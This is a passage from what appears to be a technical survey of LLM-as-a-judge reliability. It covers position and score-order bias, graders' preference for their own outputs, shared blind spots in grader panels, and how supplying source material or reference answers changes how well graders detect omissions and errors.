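|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| C2 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 |
| C3 | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |

All three models named Section 1023/1 in their written explanations for all three answers. They had detected the omission, so their middling marks reflect how much weight they gave it. If a pipeline recorded only the scores, someone who saw 5.5 for an answer without its decisive provision might wrongly conclude that the model had missed the omission.

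The examiners disagreed far more than the models did because the marking rules don't specify how to classify the reasoning when a candidate leaves out the decisive provision. A correct conclusion earns 0 or 1 if the reasoning is unusable and 7 or 8 if it is good. Examiner A decided the omission made the reasoning unusable, while B and C considered the reasoning good or nearly so. The three models mostly rated it "acceptable", which falls in between. None of these marks is plainly wrong under the rules as written.

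These graders also had an unusual amount of help, because the official answer named the provision to look for. The result therefore doesn't show that a model would notice a missing legal exception unaided. Supplying the missing item also solves only part of the problem, since someone still has to decide how much the omission should lower the grade. DeLucia and colleagues saw the same problem when graders of medical answers mentioned a gap but dismissed it as minor.

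It helps to collect the two judgements separately. The grader can list what is missing, and a fixed rule written by people who know the field can then turn the list into a mark or a decision. If the grader fails to list a missing item, the team needs a better way to find omissions. If the grader lists the item but the answer still passes, the team needs to change the rule. For a grader already in use, reading a sample of its explanations alongside the scores gives a rough version of the same diagnosis.

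Agreement among graders is a poor guide to whether the rule is right. Akarajaradwong and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as kappa. Across all 15 answers, it was 0.77 for the three models and 0.36 for the examiners. Without the three disputed answers, it was 0.79 for the models and 0.73 for the examiners. The models' apparent advantage came almost entirely from those three answers, where they agreed with one another on a point the rules had left open.

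Most of the wider panel was also lenient. On the disputed answers, 22 of the 26 models gave average marks in or near the range that examiners B and C used, and none reproduced examiner A's strict reading. GPT-5.4 Nano came closest, with an average of 2.33. A team that chose the grader that agreed most with the average examiner would favour the lenient reading without having discussed it. If an answer should fail for leaving out the decisive provision, the marking rules have to state that, because switching to another model on this panel would not have produced the strict mark.

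## Order of presentation and preference for the grader's own outputs

Position bias is a preference that depends on where an option appears in the prompt. A tester can measure it by having the grader compare the same two answers in both orders. It is easier to isolate than length bias because swapping the answers doesn't change their content, whereas a longer answer may be better.

Suppose a user asks how to bleed a radiator. Two answers give the same five steps in the same words, but only one starts with a warning to switch the heating off and let the water cool. The grader sees the complete answer first and picks it. When the tester swaps the order, the grader again picks the first answer, which is now the one without the warning. A tester who tried only the first order would have concluded that the grader noticed the missing warning.

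### What swapping can and can't do

Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, a method for combining the verdicts of graders and people, describe the effect of order with one extra term. When answer i comes first and answer j second,

P(grader picks i) = σ(sᵢ − sⱼ + b)

Here σ is the function that turns any number into a probability, as in the length correction for AlpacaEval. The scores sᵢ and sⱼ are how highly the grader rates each answer before any effect of order, and b is the effect of order, positive if the grader favours the answer shown first. When answer i comes second, +b becomes −b.

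With b set at 0.8, a moderate preference for the first place, the chance that the grader picks the complete answer is as follows.

| Grader's rating advantage for the complete answer | Complete answer first | Complete answer second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 31% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 75% | 38% | 56% |
| 3 | 98% | 90% | 94% |

The radiator answers resemble the middle row. The grader gives the warning a little credit, but less than it gives an answer for being shown first, so it is more likely to pick whichever answer comes first. If the complete answer is far better, as in the last row, order hardly matters. In the top row, the grader gives the warning no credit, so averaging the two orders removes the order bias but leaves the grader picking the complete answer 50% of the time, which is chance.

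Swapping the order of the answers corrects the measurement but doesn't improve the grader. Suppose a grader notices the missing item in 20 pairs out of 100 and picks the first answer in the other 80. It gets all 100 right if the complete answer always comes first, but only 20 if it always comes second. Running both orders and counting a split verdict as a tie, worth half a point, gives a paired discrimination of 0.60 (20 + ½ × 80, out of 100), which fairly describes a grader that notices one omission in five.

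A strong order effect can also hide some of a grader's ability. With a rating advantage of 0.3 and an order effect b of 3, the grader picks the complete answer 96% of the time when it comes first and 6% when it comes second. The average is 51%, compared with 57% if there were no order effect. For this reason, Cai and colleagues estimate b separately instead of averaging the two probabilities.

Estimating b doesn't require running every pair twice. Take three answers, P, Q and R, and compare them in a circle so that each comes first once. Writing each answer's letter for its score, the log-odds of the three comparisons add up to

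(P − Q + b) + (Q − R + b) + (R − P + b) = 3b

When a grader compares the same two answers in both orders, their scores cancel and only the order effect remains. A single comparison can't separate the order effect from one answer's score advantage. A log-odds of 1.1 could come from a score advantage of 0.3 and an order effect of 0.8, or the other way round. No similar method isolates the effect of length, because an answer has the same length in every comparison.

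Order matters most when one system's answers always appear in the same position, as they may when a team compares each new version with a fixed baseline. Cai and colleagues collected more than 410,000 verdicts from 21 graders in both orders, then simulated a design in which only 5% of the comparisons were swapped. With five order-sensitive graders, a ranking method that ignored order predicted human preferences markedly worse under this design, while the method with an extra term for order stayed stable.

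### How large the effect is

Norman and colleagues measured position bias on MT-Bench as how far the share of comparisons won by the answer shown first was from one half. Across their 21 graders, it ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. A value of 0.192 means that the grader chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time, but the measure doesn't show which position.

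Small and cheap models tended to have the largest values, but size and age don't reliably predict a particular grader's bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash, from the same family as the least biased grader, scored 0.125. GPT-5.4 scored 0.083, while its smaller version, GPT-5.4-mini, scored only 0.013. Norman and colleagues had predicted that three newer models designed to reason before answering would all score below 0.05, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro did. Reasoning was switched off, however, so the results did not fully test the prediction.

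A grader can have a low position bias and still give unstable verdicts. When it judges every pair in both orders and never declares a tie, its position bias is half the difference between the share of pairs in which it picks the answer shown first both times and the share in which it picks the answer shown second both times. If each share is 20%, the position bias is zero, but the verdict flips on 40% of pairs when the answers swap places. A tester should therefore report this flip rate as well.

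The published figures don't fit this relationship exactly. Llama 3.3 70B has a position bias of 0.057, which would require at least 11.4% of its verdicts to flip, but its reported flip rate on MT-Bench is 7.7%. Ties may explain the mismatch. A grader that declares many ties picks the first answer less than half the time even if order has no effect on it, and the measure would count that as bias.

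Repeating a comparison in the same order doesn't reveal position bias. Qwen 3 8B had the largest position bias in the study and also the most repeatable verdicts, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 0.988. A grader that always picks the first answer would be perfectly repeatable, so high repeatability doesn't show that the verdicts are correct.

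The size of the effect also depends on the task. In *BayesJudge*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) had three inexpensive graders compare pairs of news summaries from SummEval in both orders. The table shows how many pairs received a verdict that depended on the order, along with the position bias that Norman and colleagues found on MT-Bench.

| Grader | Pairs affected by order | First summary both times | Second summary both times | Other inconsistent verdicts | Position bias on MT-Bench |
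|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 | 113 | 0.041 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 27 | 273 | 29 | 0.047 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 | 36 | not tested |

Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever summary came second in both orders for 794 pairs, and whichever came first in both orders for one pair. If the sample was the 1,000 pairs that the study used for its main tests, this is a position bias of about 0.40, ten times the same model's figure on MT-Bench. Zhang and colleagues told the graders to reply with a single letter, without reasons, and two summaries of the same article are often much alike. Either could have enlarged the effect, but nobody has tested which did. A published figure for a grader may be badly wrong for a team's own task, and the team can check by running the grader once more with the answers swapped.

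### Close pairs

An incomplete answer and its complete version are about as close as two different answers can be. If b stays the same while the difference in quality shrinks, the equation predicts more flips. The best evidence for this comes from *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which collected 650 questions and two sets of six answers to each. Six models of very different ability wrote the easy set, while Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all of the hard set, so the hard set's answers were much closer in quality. Thirteen graders compared every pair in both orders.

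| Grader | Inconsistent pairs, easy set | Inconsistent pairs, hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 50.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 27.9% | 46.4% |
| Average of all thirteen | 15% | 41% |

Inconsistency nearly tripled on average. This doesn't seem to depend on which model wrote the answers, since one grader's rate barely changed when a Qwen model's answers replaced Gemini's.

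These percentages reflect both position bias and randomness. Feng and colleagues ran the graders at their default settings, which can produce different answers to the same prompt, and they counted a pair as inconsistent if the grader declared a tie in one order and a winner in the other. A grader that chose between two equal answers by tossing a coin would be inconsistent half the time. With ties allowed, a grader that ignores order can be inconsistent at most two thirds of the time, which happens if it picks among the three verdicts at random. In a separate check on 1,120 pairs, an older model, Llama 3 8B, was inconsistent on 76.2%, so order must cause at least some of its inconsistency. For most graders in the table, it is unknown how much of the inconsistency comes from position bias and how much from randomness.

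People were inconsistent too, on 14.5% of pairs in the easy set and 33.2% in the hard one. Different people saw the two orders of each pair, so these figures include ordinary disagreement between readers and aren't directly comparable with the graders'.

Other results mostly agree. Norman and colleagues found that the median flip rate across sixteen graders rose from 9% on MT-Bench to 17% on JudgeBench, whose pairs are harder to judge. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 12.7% to 38%. But Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped only a little over half as often on JudgeBench as on MT-Bench. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) also cites earlier work by Shi and colleagues, who found that position bias depends strongly on the gap in quality between two answers and not on their difference in length.

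Presentation order therefore probably affects verdicts on pairs that differ by one omission more than verdicts on ordinary pairs, at least with cheaper graders. However, none of these studies tested such pairs, and the two exceptions in the JudgeBench results mean that a strong grader might not show this pattern.

More consistent graders tend to be more accurate. Across the thirteen models, inconsistency on the easy set had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the error rate on the adversarial part of LLMBar. This makes the swap test a simple way to discard bad graders without human labels, but it can't identify graders that detect omissions. A grader that rates every incomplete answer equal to the complete version is perfectly consistent even though it misses every omission.

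Scoring each answer separately avoids the question of which answer comes first, but it may also change the verdict. On the hard set, GPT-5-Chat's separate scores matched its direct comparisons for only 41.5% of pairs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's matched for 32.5%. Separate scoring also has its own order effect.

### The order of score options

A prompt for scoring one answer often lists the possible scores with a description of each, so grading is much like answering a multiple-choice question. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues tested whether a score's position in the list affects how often a grader picks it. They used six openly available models and ten orderings of a five-point scale, with each score appearing in each position twice. A grader that ignored order would pick each position 20% of the time.

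Gemma-3-27B picked the option shown last 29% of the time on a set of stories and 31% on SummEval, but picked the first only 14% and 12% of the time. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first option, picking it 26% and 28% of the time. The larger GPT-OSS-120B picked almost evenly across positions. All six models saw the same prompts, so the differences in the direction of the bias come from the models.

If a grader favours the last option on a scale listed from 1 to 5, it favours the top mark and will probably pass more incomplete answers. Listing the scale from 5 to 1 would make it stricter with complete and incomplete answers alike, so a team that reorders its scale has to set its threshold again.

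The order of the criteria also affects scores. When a prompt asked for scores on several qualities at once, moving a quality to a different place in the list changed its score in 58 of 60 tests, by as much as 0.8 points on the five-point scale. A completeness score may therefore depend on its place in the list.

These shifts can change which answer wins. On sets of four answers to the same prompt, averaging scores over the ten orderings gave a different top answer from the usual ordering in 15% to 41% of cases. Some of these changes may come from ties rather than bias, because a single ordering produces whole-number scores, which often tie, while averaged scores rarely do. The top answer still changed in 21% to 38% of cases for GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased model.

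Telling the grader to ignore the order of the options had almost no effect. Adding a worked reference point at each end of the scale reduced the bias by about a third. Averaging over several random orderings worked better. Agreement with people improved mainly for the graders with the strongest bias, and for graders that benefited, three orderings gave about two thirds of the improvement that ten gave. As with swapping answers, averaging removes a distortion but doesn't give the grader a new way to find what an answer leaves out.

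### Preference for the grader's own outputs

Self-preference is a grader's preference for its own or its model family's outputs beyond what their quality justifies. Zheng and colleagues looked for it in 2023 by comparing the win rates that graders and people gave each model. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 about 25% higher. But both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Zheng and colleagues had too little data to say whether the bias was real.

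In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng showed that models such as GPT-4 could tell their own summaries from those of other models and people more often than chance. As they trained models to recognise their own text better, the models' preference for that text also grew. A grader can therefore recognise its own answer even when the writer's name has been removed.

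Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues mention a simpler explanation from Wataoka and colleagues that does not require a model to recognise its own text. Models tend to prefer text with low perplexity, meaning wording they can easily predict. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, and so does text from closely related models.

Some self-preference is justified, because a strong model should pick its own complete answer over a weaker model's incomplete one. A high rate of self-preference may mean only that the grader also wrote the best answers in the test. Human votes can't fully settle whether the preference is justified, because people overlook omissions too.

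Two studies from 2025 used an outside standard to separate deserved preference for a grader's own answers from bias. *Beyond the Surface* subtracts a trusted quality score from the grader's score for its own answer, so a high score for a good answer doesn't count as bias. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* uses mathematics, factual questions and code, where the researchers could check the answers. Stronger models preferred their own answers more often, mostly because those answers were better. But when a strong model's own answer was wrong, the model was especially likely to prefer it anyway.

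Even that result has two possible causes. A grader may favour a wrong answer because it wrote the answer, or because the question is too hard for it and it would accept the same mistake from anyone. Separating the two causes requires a control. Suppose that on 200 questions the grader's own answer omits something important and a rival's answer is complete. The grader picks its own answer 90 times (45%). When the tester substitutes a third model's answer with the same gap, the grader picks the substitute 80 times (40%). Only 5 percentage points can be due to authorship. The other 40 come from failing to notice the gap or to give it enough weight. A study without the control would have counted all 45 as harmful self-preference.

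The distinction affects the remedy. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, having the model reason at length before its verdict reduced the harmful preference. Rewording an answer in a neutral style might also reduce it by removing phrasing familiar to the grader. But the reworded answer still has the same gap, so rewording can help only with the 5 points in the example. The simplest precaution is to use a grader from a different model family than the model that wrote the answers. This helps with the other 40 points only if the second family detects different things.

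### Gaps that graders share

A model that leaves the heating warning out of its own answer may also overlook its absence from someone else's. Whatever made the warning seem unnecessary when the model wrote its answer could do the same when it grades. This is an inference, because the self-preference studies above compare whole answers and the omission studies don't record what the grader would have written.

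A direct test would be fairly easy to run. The tester asks the grading model to answer each question and notes which required items it leaves out. The tester then removes items from complete answers and checks whether the grader misses a removed item more often when its own answer had also left that item out. The items it left out and the items it included should be equally important, since a model may both omit an item and overlook its absence simply because the item matters less.

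If graders miss what they would have left out, a panel of different models should help only to the extent that the models leave out different things. A hypothetical panel of three graders, each of which misses 40% of incomplete answers, shows how much this matters. In one case, their misses are independent. In the other, 30% of the incomplete answers have a gap that none of the three notices, and each grader independently misses one in seven of the rest, which again makes 40% overall.

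| | Independent misses | Shared misses |
|---|---|---|
| Missed by each grader alone | 40% | 40% |
| Missed by a majority vote | 35% | 34% |
| Missed by all three | 6% | 30% |
| Second grader's miss rate on answers that the first missed | 40% | 79% |

A majority vote helps little in either case, because it doesn't flag an answer when only one grader finds the gap. Flagging an answer when any grader objects would catch 94% of the incomplete answers if the misses were independent, but only 70% if they were shared. This rule also adds false alarms. If each grader wrongly flagged 10% of complete answers, independently of the others, the panel would flag 27% of them.

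The last row of the table is the one to measure before paying for a panel. Using outputs with known gaps, the tester calculates what share of the gaps missed by the first grader the second also missed. If that share is close to the second grader's overall miss rate, the second grader adds independent information. If it is much higher, the two graders tend to miss the same gaps. Some overlap is inevitable because certain omissions are harder for every reader to see, but a panel gains equally little from a shared miss whatever its cause.

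Different graders probably share many of the same weaknesses. In the clinical-note tests by Fox and colleagues, graders from two companies both had trouble with omissions, though the published rates don't show how often they missed the same ones. On the Thai bar exam, most of the models were lenient about the same missing provision. All three graders that Zhang and colleagues tested tended to favour the second summary, so a plain average of the three would still have favoured it. These graders lacked the opposing biases that Zhang and colleagues suggest cancel when several graders work together.

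Feng and colleagues tested panels directly, but they measured consistency, not the detection of gaps. On the hard pairs, a panel of three strong models was inconsistent 24.5% of the time, against 25.0% for its best member. A panel of weaker models was inconsistent 40.0% of the time, against 41.5% for its best member. The relative reductions were larger on the easy pairs, at 7% for the strong panel and 13% for the weaker one. Compared with their average member, both panels were about 13% less inconsistent on the hard pairs. A panel therefore gives some protection to a team that doesn't know which of its graders is best, but a team that does know gains little by adding the other two.

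Debate between copies of one model usually did worse than a single verdict. In one set-up, copies of the small model Qwen3-4B took on different roles and argued before deciding, and inconsistency on the hard pairs rose from 38.6% to 65.1%. With a larger Qwen model, inconsistency on the hard pairs fell from 64.9% to 51.8%, but elsewhere the study reports a much lower starting figure for the same model, 41.3%.

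More graders can't remove an error that all of them share, whereas human labels can. Cai and colleagues work out how many labels it takes when the aim is to rank N models by human preference. With n human comparisons and no graders, the expected error is about (N − 1) ÷ 2n. Using the graders' consensus as the ranking, and the human comparisons only to set its scale, gives an error of about Δ + 1 ÷ 2n, where Δ is the fixed cost of any disagreement between the graders' consensus and people. (Both errors are in log loss, a standard penalty for assigning wrong probabilities.) With 20 models, the two are equal when

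19 ÷ 2n = Δ + 1 ÷ 2n, so n = 9 ÷ Δ

If Δ is 0.01, the consensus is a better guide than human comparisons alone until a team has about 900 comparisons. Adding graders that share the same blind spot does not change Δ. The calculation assumes that the consensus is known exactly, so in practice which is better also depends on how many grader verdicts the team has.

On data from Chatbot Arena, the consensus of 21 graders produced good rankings with few human labels, so panels are useful for ranking models. They are less suited to finding omissions, because the people who supply the labels may overlook the same gaps as the graders, and then Δ will look small even though both are wrong. The labels have to come from people who check each answer against the source or a list of required items.

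## Choosing what the grader sees: task, source and reference answer

A grader can compare an answer with its source only if the source is in the prompt. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example in which a user asked an assistant for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that the cost could not be determined from them. A grader that saw only this reply judged it three times and found nothing wrong. When the same grader also saw the passages, it flagged the reply, because the first passage gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot, and possibly up to $400 to $500.

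The information was available, but the reply said it was missing. Saying so is normally right when information really is missing, but here a user who trusted the reply would have stopped looking for it.

### Why the answer alone isn't enough

The same reply would have been correct if the passages hadn't mentioned cost. A grader given only the reply has identical input in both cases, so it can't treat them differently. If it flags the reply with probability f, its detection rate and false-alarm rate are both f, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5, which is chance. (Balanced accuracy equals AUC for a grader that answers only yes or no.) A larger model, longer reasoning or more votes can change f, but the two rates stay equal. The general version of this result is the data-processing inequality from information theory, which states that processing a message cannot add information about its origin.

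Training gives the grader some outside information. It may suggest what building work costs, or that three passages about house extensions probably mention a price. That helps with errors that contradict common knowledge, but not with facts specific to one case. If someone cleanly deletes a penicillin allergy from a clinical note, the result can read exactly like a sound note about a patient with no allergies.

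### What the source adds

Kumar and colleagues tested graders on seven public datasets. They kept the model, instructions and scoring the same and changed whether the grader saw the material the output was supposed to be consistent with. One dataset, LLM-AggreFact, contains claims that people had checked against documents. On 1,100 of these claims, three graders had balanced accuracies of 0.565 to 0.587 without the document and 0.775 to 0.795 with it.

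The graders were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Without the document, their scores were within 0.022 of one another, even though Opus cost 10 to 17 times as much per token as Gemini, the cheapest. Giving Gemini the document raised its score from 0.575 to 0.795 and cut its false-alarm rate from 43% to 15%. Together, these figures imply that its detection rate rose from about 58% to 74%.

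Showing a grader the source can also help mainly by making it flag fewer correct sentences. When Gemini checked sentences from news summaries without the article, it flagged 93% of the wrong sentences but also 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged 84% of the wrong sentences and 31% of the correct ones, so a flag was much better evidence of an error.

Giving the grader the source helped little on summaries of long documents, raising balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700. Asking the grader to restate the document before judging lowered it to 0.665, even though the restatements were largely faithful. Graders can have trouble using a long document even when it is in the prompt.

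The size of the improvement is less certain where graders had to point out particular errors in a longer answer, because it depends on how the errors they reported are matched to those people had marked. With one matching method, the detection rate was 65% without the source and 91% with it. With a stricter method, based on overlapping quotations, it was 95% without the source and 92% with it, because graders without the source had quoted so much of the text. The LLM-AggreFact results don't have this problem, since the grader only had to say whether each claim was supported.

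Kumar and colleagues, who work for a company called Hosho, recorded 83 testable predictions before running the relevant experiments. They tested 81, of which 32 met the thresholds they had set and 50 at least went in the predicted direction. Most of the predictions that derived exact quantities from their theory failed. They recorded the predictions in a private repository, so outsiders can't yet confirm the dates. Their most reliable result is the difference between graders with and without the source, which held across several datasets.

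### What carries over to omissions

Most labels in these datasets mark errors present in the text. The general argument applies to omissions too, since a grader can't detect the omission of a passage it hasn't seen. But a grader that has the source may still miss what was left out. The graders that Fox and colleagues tested had the full transcript and still missed most omissions.

The most relevant results come from IFEval, a set of instructions with constraints that a program can check, such as required keywords or a minimum length. Without seeing the instruction, the grader detected 37.5% of the unmet constraints, although it had a list of the types of constraint that might apply. When it saw the instruction, it detected 77.9%. The improvement was 57 percentage points when the instruction had one constraint, but only about 33 when it had two or three. This would fit the search explanation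 for missed omissions, in which the grader doesn't reliably check every item. Some IFEval constraints concern format rather than content, so 77.9% isn't an estimate of how often a grader would notice a missing fact.

In translation, however, Kumar and colleagues found that showing the grader the original sentence lowered overall error detection by 7 points for English to German and by 11 for English to Russian. They had predicted that it would help most with omissions, less with mistranslations and least with fluency errors. They suggest that the original drew the grader's attention towards meaning, in a language it reads less well, and away from other errors.

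The study also found that a grader may need only a small part of the source. For answers to questions about retrieved passages, the grader was given only the three source sentences nearest each claim, which made up 11% of the source. Its detection rate was 90.8%, compared with 92.7% when it had the whole source, and it produced somewhat more false alarms.

This saving probably doesn't extend to omissions, because the selection starts from the claims in the answer and a missing fact has no claim there. If a note doesn't mention an allergy, a search for the transcript sentences closest to the note's claims is unlikely to return the sentence about the allergy. A team that has to shorten the source should therefore select passages according to what the task requires. It can leave some irrelevant material in, since burying the true source among ten unrelated documents lowered detection by only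 five points. Giving the grader another question's passages instead was worse, raising its false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer.

Numbering the source sentences and requiring the grader to cite one for every complaint reduced false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, but also lowered detection by half a point. This method should suit omissions well, because the grader can cite the source sentence that contains the missing fact and a reviewer can check it in seconds. However, the study did not test the method on omissions.

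The grader also needs the task, because the task determines what a complete answer contains. But the question is a poor substitute for the source. On one set of questions, a grader without the source flagged 20% of correct answers when given only the answer, and 54% when also given the question. It may have worked out its own answer and marked down any that didn't match, although the two prompts also differed in wording.

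### Feedback from a grader that can't see the task

Many systems send a grader's comments back to the model that wrote the answer and ask for a revision. Kumar and colleagues tested this on IFEval, factual questions and maths problems. An automatic check, rather than a grader, scored the answers before and after one revision.

| Feedback to the writing model | IFEval constraints met | Factual questions right | Maths problems right |
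|---|---|---|---|
| Before any revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Comments from a grader without the material | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Comments from a grader with the material | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Only an instruction to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Exact result of the automatic check | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On IFEval, comments from the grader without the material led the writing model to fix 90 unmet constraints and break 331 that it had already met. With only an instruction to revise, the model fixed 98 and broke 56, so the comments led to no more fixes and about six times as many broken constraints. In 185 of the 331 cases, the grader had wrongly reported the constraint as unmet. In the other 146, the grader hadn't mentioned the constraint, and the model broke it while changing something else. Over three rounds on a smaller sample, the share of constraints met fell from 85% to 68%.

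That grader saw neither the request nor the constraints, a harsher condition than most products would create. In a follow-up, the grader saw the user's request but not the constraints, as happens when a company puts its requirements in a system prompt (standing instructions that the user doesn't see). The share of constraints met still fell by 8 points. On factual questions, the grader saw the question and lacked only the source, but revising with its comments gave nearly the same result as revising with no comments.

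Access to the material doesn't guarantee useful feedback. Gemini's comments barely improved the factual answers and slightly harmed the maths answers. Claude Haiku 4.5's comments, made with the same access, raised scores on all three tasks, by 7, 16 and 6 points. A team that automates revisions should compare them with revisions made without comments. It should also check the whole revised answer again, because fixing one omission can remove something else the task required.

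### When a reference answer helps

A reference answer can replace the source when the question has one correct answer. Graders given neither a source nor a reference answer tend to be lenient. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested twelve graders and found that their scores clustered near the top of the scale, because most responses look strong when the grader has nothing to compare them with.

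Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, studied the same problem in three languages. They first tested each grader's knowledge of the task it would judge, and then whether its verdicts changed when they added a reference answer or moved it within the prompt. Without a reference, the graders tended to accept wrong answers. In the most extreme case, adding one reversed 85% of the correct-or-incorrect verdicts. On a sample that people had also marked, the changes generally agreed with the human judgements. They advise testing a grader on a sample with reference answers before using it without them. If adding the references changes many verdicts, the grader's unaided verdicts on the remaining answers deserve little trust.

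Small models may depend almost entirely on the reference answer when grading calculated quantities. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) tested graders on 4,530 answers to questions about a type of solar cell. With the reference answer, the small model Qwen3-8B agreed with the computed result 85% of the time but accepted 17% of the wrong answers. Without it, neither Qwen3-8B nor a 14-billion-parameter model could reliably tell right answers from wrong ones.

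Kumar and colleagues compared references with source material directly, using Gemini 2.5 Flash on two kinds of task. The table gives its balanced accuracy.

| What the grader saw besides the output | Questions with one right answer | News summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Neither source nor reference | 0.645 | 0.565 |
| Source | 0.852 | 0.769 |
| Reference | 0.919 | 0.552 |
| Source and reference | about 0.90 | 0.618 |

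On questions with one right answer, giving the grader the reference answer worked better than giving it the source. Part of the advantage arises because a correct answer repeats the reference, so the grader can easily recognise the match. Detecting wrong answers is a fairer test, and the reference's lead there was smaller, at 88% against 85%. The result comes from an exploratory experiment on a single dataset, though two repeat runs gave nearly the same figures.

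On news summaries, giving the grader only the reference worked no better than giving it nothing to compare with. Adding the reference to the article raised the false-alarm rate from 31% to 70%. Each reference was a good summary written by a person, but many other good summaries of the same article would have selected different facts. When an output contained a true sentence that the reference didn't cover, the grader tended to report it as unsupported, even when it also had the article. Kumar and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the grader relies on the reference because comparing two short texts is easier than searching a long article.

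Those false alarms concern sentences that the output contains. When a grader checks for omissions, a single reference could cause both false alarms and misses. Suppose an article reports that a bridge will close for repairs, and the reference summary gives the date, the cost and a quotation from the mayor. A summary that replaces the quotation with the diversion for ambulances would look incomplete next to the reference. A summary that matches the reference on every point would pass, although it leaves out the diversion.

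*To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested fast decision models as possible replacements for ordinary graders and found a similar limit. With a reference answer, eleven of the fourteen models scored between 90.3% and 93.4% on JudgeBench, where most questions have a definite answer. On a test of following precise instructions, one of the models scored 28% with a reference answer and 50% with a checklist. An example of a good response doesn't show which of its features the instructions required.

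### When the reference is incomplete

Even for factual questions, a reference may list only some of the acceptable answers. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), the grader compared 624 answers with references and was too lenient on 5 and too strict on 66. Most of those 66 had incomplete references. In that test, a match with the reference was therefore good evidence that an answer was right, but a mismatch was much weaker evidence that it was wrong. An answer that doesn't match needs a second check against the source.

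Graders sometimes seem too strict because they reject answers for omissions that people accept. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a grader with people on legal questions that had official answers. The grader rejected 15% of the answers that people accepted and accepted only 3% of those that people rejected. Some of the answers it rejected were consistent with the official answer but less specific. Such a rejection is right if the missing detail affects what a client should do, and a false alarm otherwise. The official answer alone can't settle which it is, because it doesn't mark which details are essential.

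A reference written by an expert may also have gaps, as Fox and colleagues found in clinicians' notes. A grader that relies on such a reference will tend to pass any answer with the same gaps. Before using references to find omissions, a team should check a sample of them against the source.

### When the grader disregards the reference

A correct reference is useful only if the grader follows it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging Against the Reference* by replacing correct reference answers with wrong ones. For one question about a goalkeeper, they changed the reference from "Gianluigi Buffon" to "Joyce John II", who isn't a footballer. The grader had to decide whether an answer agreed with its reference, so an answer naming Joyce John II should have passed.

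The table shows how often five of the thirteen graders gave the right verdict when the new reference was a random answer of the same type. SciQ contains science questions, and PopQA consists mostly of questions about people.

| Grader | SciQ, original reference | SciQ, changed reference | PopQA, original reference | PopQA, changed reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 99.2% | 85.7% |
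| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 98.0% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 99.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen3-30B with reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% | 99.7% | 97.8% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 99.7% | 99.3% |

Half the answers matched the changed reference and half matched the original, so a grader that rejected everything would have scored 50%. Accuracy fell especially sharply on answers that matched the changed reference, which the graders often marked wrong.

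The cause seems to be a conflict between the reference answer and what the models had learned in training. When Lee and colleagues changed the reference to the answer the grader would have given, the problem almost disappeared. The problem was worse when the substitute was a famous person. Asking for step-by-step reasoning, giving examples and adding detailed instructions did not solve it.

GPT-5's accuracy fell by at most 2.8 points on any of the four datasets, although Lee and colleagues describe the drop as substantial in every grader. They rightly note that larger models weren't consistently better within a family, but the results for GPT-5 and for Qwen with reasoning show that the weakness is not inevitable. Teams should therefore test the model they plan to use. The weakness matters most when the correct answer has changed since the grader's training, as with a new legal limit or an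 updated dose.

Other graders follow a reference even when it is wrong. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) tested graders on the values that an AI system passes to other software, such as a date in a booking request. The researchers replaced the correct value in the reference with a wrong one and left the rest unchanged. On two benchmarks, all four graders then accepted 15 to 57 percentage points fewer of the correct values and 20 to 58 points more of the wrong ones.

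The two findings are compatible. A model may have learned who a famous goalkeeper is, but its training doesn't favor any particular booking date, so little in it conflicts with the reference. Neither study tested whether a grader enforces a required item that it would otherwise treat as unnecessary. A team can test this by adding an unusual but legitimate requirement to a few references and checking whether the grader fails answers that omit it.

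### When the grader receives an incomplete record

Reference material can also mislead by leaving things out. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested whether graders could tell if an answer cited a document that a later one had replaced. They used 48 replacements among RFCs, the documents that set out technical standards for the internet. The grader saw the titles, dates and summaries of both the old and the new document, but no statement that one replaced the other. In some versions, it also saw a line from a record of replacements.

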